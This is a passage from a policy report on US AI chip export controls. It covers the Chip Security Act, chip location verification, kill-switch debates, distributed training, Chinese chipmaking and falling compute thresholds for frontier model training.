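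No method will stop smuggling completely. Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but he says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required high-performance AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export, and required exporters to report credible evidence that chips had been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026.

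In June Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the annual defence bill. Within a year of its becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a reliable way to verify whether any advanced AI chip sent to a foreign country, or transferred within one, had been illegally diverted. Acceptable methods include:

- periodic inspections or stocktakes at the approved site
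- periodic confirmation by a reliable company that it still controls all its chips and can account for them
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server.

The department could demand different methods from different regions and companies. It could also record each exported chip's location and user, and require companies to report chips whose location they couldn't confirm.

The amendment is milder than many proposals for chip-level control. It doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It doesn't cover chips inside the US, or chips neither designed nor marketed for AI data centres. The department would study stronger mechanisms within two years and could then take up to two more years to impose them.

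On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it the same week. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act among three chip measures in the bill. The Act isn't law yet, and negotiators may have changed its details since June. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened another of the three, the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

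The defence bill is an unusually good way to pass these measures because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Another of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Washington currently allows the older H200 into China case by case.

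### Can chipmakers do it, and should they?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking is feasible. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

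Foster wants the bill to pass, so he isn't neutral, but IAPS and CSET also consider timed replies feasible. The association's word "untested" is fairer, because nobody has run such a system on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners would prefer it to fail.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to rely on location alone, though knowing that a chip sold to Singapore is no longer there would still help an investigator. The November rule on remote access addresses such intermediaries by requiring data centres to investigate their customers, which a timing test cannot do.

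Some critics think the act is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections needn't be surprise inspections, and that an owner with enough warning can hide violations. Rehman also finds the deadlines too long for such a fast-changing technology. The Commerce Department could fix both problems without a new law by requiring surprise visits in its regulations and acting before the deadlines, which the act allows. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes several checks that the government could introduce in about a year.

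Security experts worry more about mechanisms that can switch a chip off. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that a built-in kill switch would help hackers, because anyone who gained control of it could disable hospitals or power grids as well as the intended target. A timed reply is less risky because it reveals roughly where a chip is but doesn't let anyone control it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says that such checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That depends partly on who sees the records, because a list of every chip's location and user would interest spies as well as regulators.

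### Chips already in use

Millions of AI chips are already in data centres, and no law can add a security block to them. A software update could add location checks to some of them, but the owner of a smuggled chip has good reason to refuse the update. Under Huizenga's version, a chip already in a foreign country would need a security mechanism only if its owner re-exported it or transferred it within that country.

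Old chips will provide a shrinking share of the world's computing capacity if the world keeps building new ones at a high rate. If total capacity doubled every year, the chips in use today would provide a sixteenth of it after four years, even if none of them broke. Controls on new chips could therefore cover most of the world's AI computation within several years, but they would not restrict a group that already had enough old chips for its purpose.

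### Weaker chips and ordinary networks

A buyer who can't get fast chips can use more slow ones. It takes about 670,000 H20s to match the arithmetic of 100,000 H100s. At 400 watts each, the H20s need nearly four times as much electricity, along with many more links between chips and a much bigger building. This is expensive and makes the buyer easier to detect. The H20 is less of a handicap for running a trained model, which depends more on memory speed.

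Regulators could lower the threshold, but that would cover more ordinary chips. Ansari cites research showing that a limit low enough to catch small but dangerous AI systems would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

New training methods weaken the limits on links by letting each group of chips work alone for longer between exchanges, which can cut data traffic to about a hundredth of the usual amount. The limit of one gigabyte a second would then add about 23 days, instead of six years, to a run of a million steps. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. The groups of chips training one such model, INTELLECT-1, exchanged data only once every 38 minutes.

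Those models are small by today's standards. Training a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, some 1,700 times fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>. It is unclear whether the new methods will work as well for the largest models. If they do, inspectors will have no single large building to look for, and each cloud company will see only part of a training run unless the companies share information.

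Milton Mueller, an internet policy scholar whom Ansari considers the strongest sceptic on this point, argues that AI computation is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would take total control of the world's computers and networks. He would be right if any computer would do, but spreading a job over many places doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, so anyone who needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations still wants AI chips. An expiring licence would work on each chip wherever it was, so distributed training weakens inspections and limits on links much more than it would weaken licences.

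### Chips from other factories

All these controls depend on buyers having no other supplier. China is spending heavily to make its own AI chips, and experts disagree about how much progress it has made. Ansari cites one assessment that China is generations behind in the most advanced chipmaking equipment and another that Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that the H200 sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but don't appear to be slowing China's push to make its own chips. Stricter controls might not help either. In a game-theory model that Ansari describes, very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, and very loose ones let smugglers through. The MATCH Act instead presses American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

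A chip with a tracker or an off-switch is also less attractive than one without. Huizenga's version allows the Commerce Department to waive its requirements if they unduly burden American companies and enough untracked foreign chips are available. The CAIS Action Fund argues that tracking could instead let the government approve more sales, because without it the government must either restrict exports broadly or accept smuggling.

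If more ambitious controls, such as on-chip meters and off-switches, take six to eight years to develop and spread, other countries may by then be making enough good chips to do without chips that have them.

### Who can switch the chips off?

Countries that import chips have an obvious reason to object to a remote off-switch: someone else would control it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and within days Reber denied that there was any kill switch. A year later, when Congress moved to put the three chip measures into the defence bill, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

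Ansari considers this problem political and doubts that better engineering can solve it. He rates remote disabling as needing technical research and as politically speculative. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which many proposals take as a model, inspects nuclear facilities with its members' consent and can't shut a facility down remotely.

One proposed remedy is to divide the secret key among several governments, so that no single country controls the chips. In Petrie's design, chips need a continual supply of signatures to keep working. If every government had to sign, any one could stop all the chips in the world by refusing. If a majority were enough, no single government could do that, but a majority could still cut off a country it disliked.

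The authoriser could also lose its key, which would permanently stop the chips. Petrie suggests keeping several encrypted copies of the key in different places, and issuing licences that last for days so that a broken connection doesn't immediately stop anyone's work. However, longer licences also give a thief more time to use a stolen chip.

The Chip Security Act avoids most of this argument by leaving out the kill switch, so a chip keeps working even when a landmark detects it in the wrong country.

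### Models that need less computation

Developers keep finding ways to do the same task with fewer operations, which may be the hardest problem for any fixed limit. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, smuggling and gaps in enforcement have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of about 13 each year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, or 1/750 as much. These are the costs of using a model, so they are most relevant to controls on who can run one.

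Training has become more efficient too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A worldwide ban on training runs above that size would therefore have allowed some of the most capable models of 2026. He also wrote that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computation went into Claude models, which is a problem for a regulator who has to rely on estimates.

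Regulators can lower a limit as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts do this regularly, cutting the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less computation than before. But as the limit falls, a rule meant for a few giant companies eventually applies to universities and small businesses too. A lower limit also does not cover existing models, which developers can adapt for a new purpose with less than 1% of the computation used to train them.

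Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to find and test better methods as well as for the final training run, and a company with many chips can use every improvement to build something stronger. Limits on chips can therefore keep one developer behind another while they remain effective, but they are much worse at keeping a particular ability out of reach, because better algorithms reduce the computation it requires. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take fewer than 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> in three years, which 100 H100s could perform in under five months.
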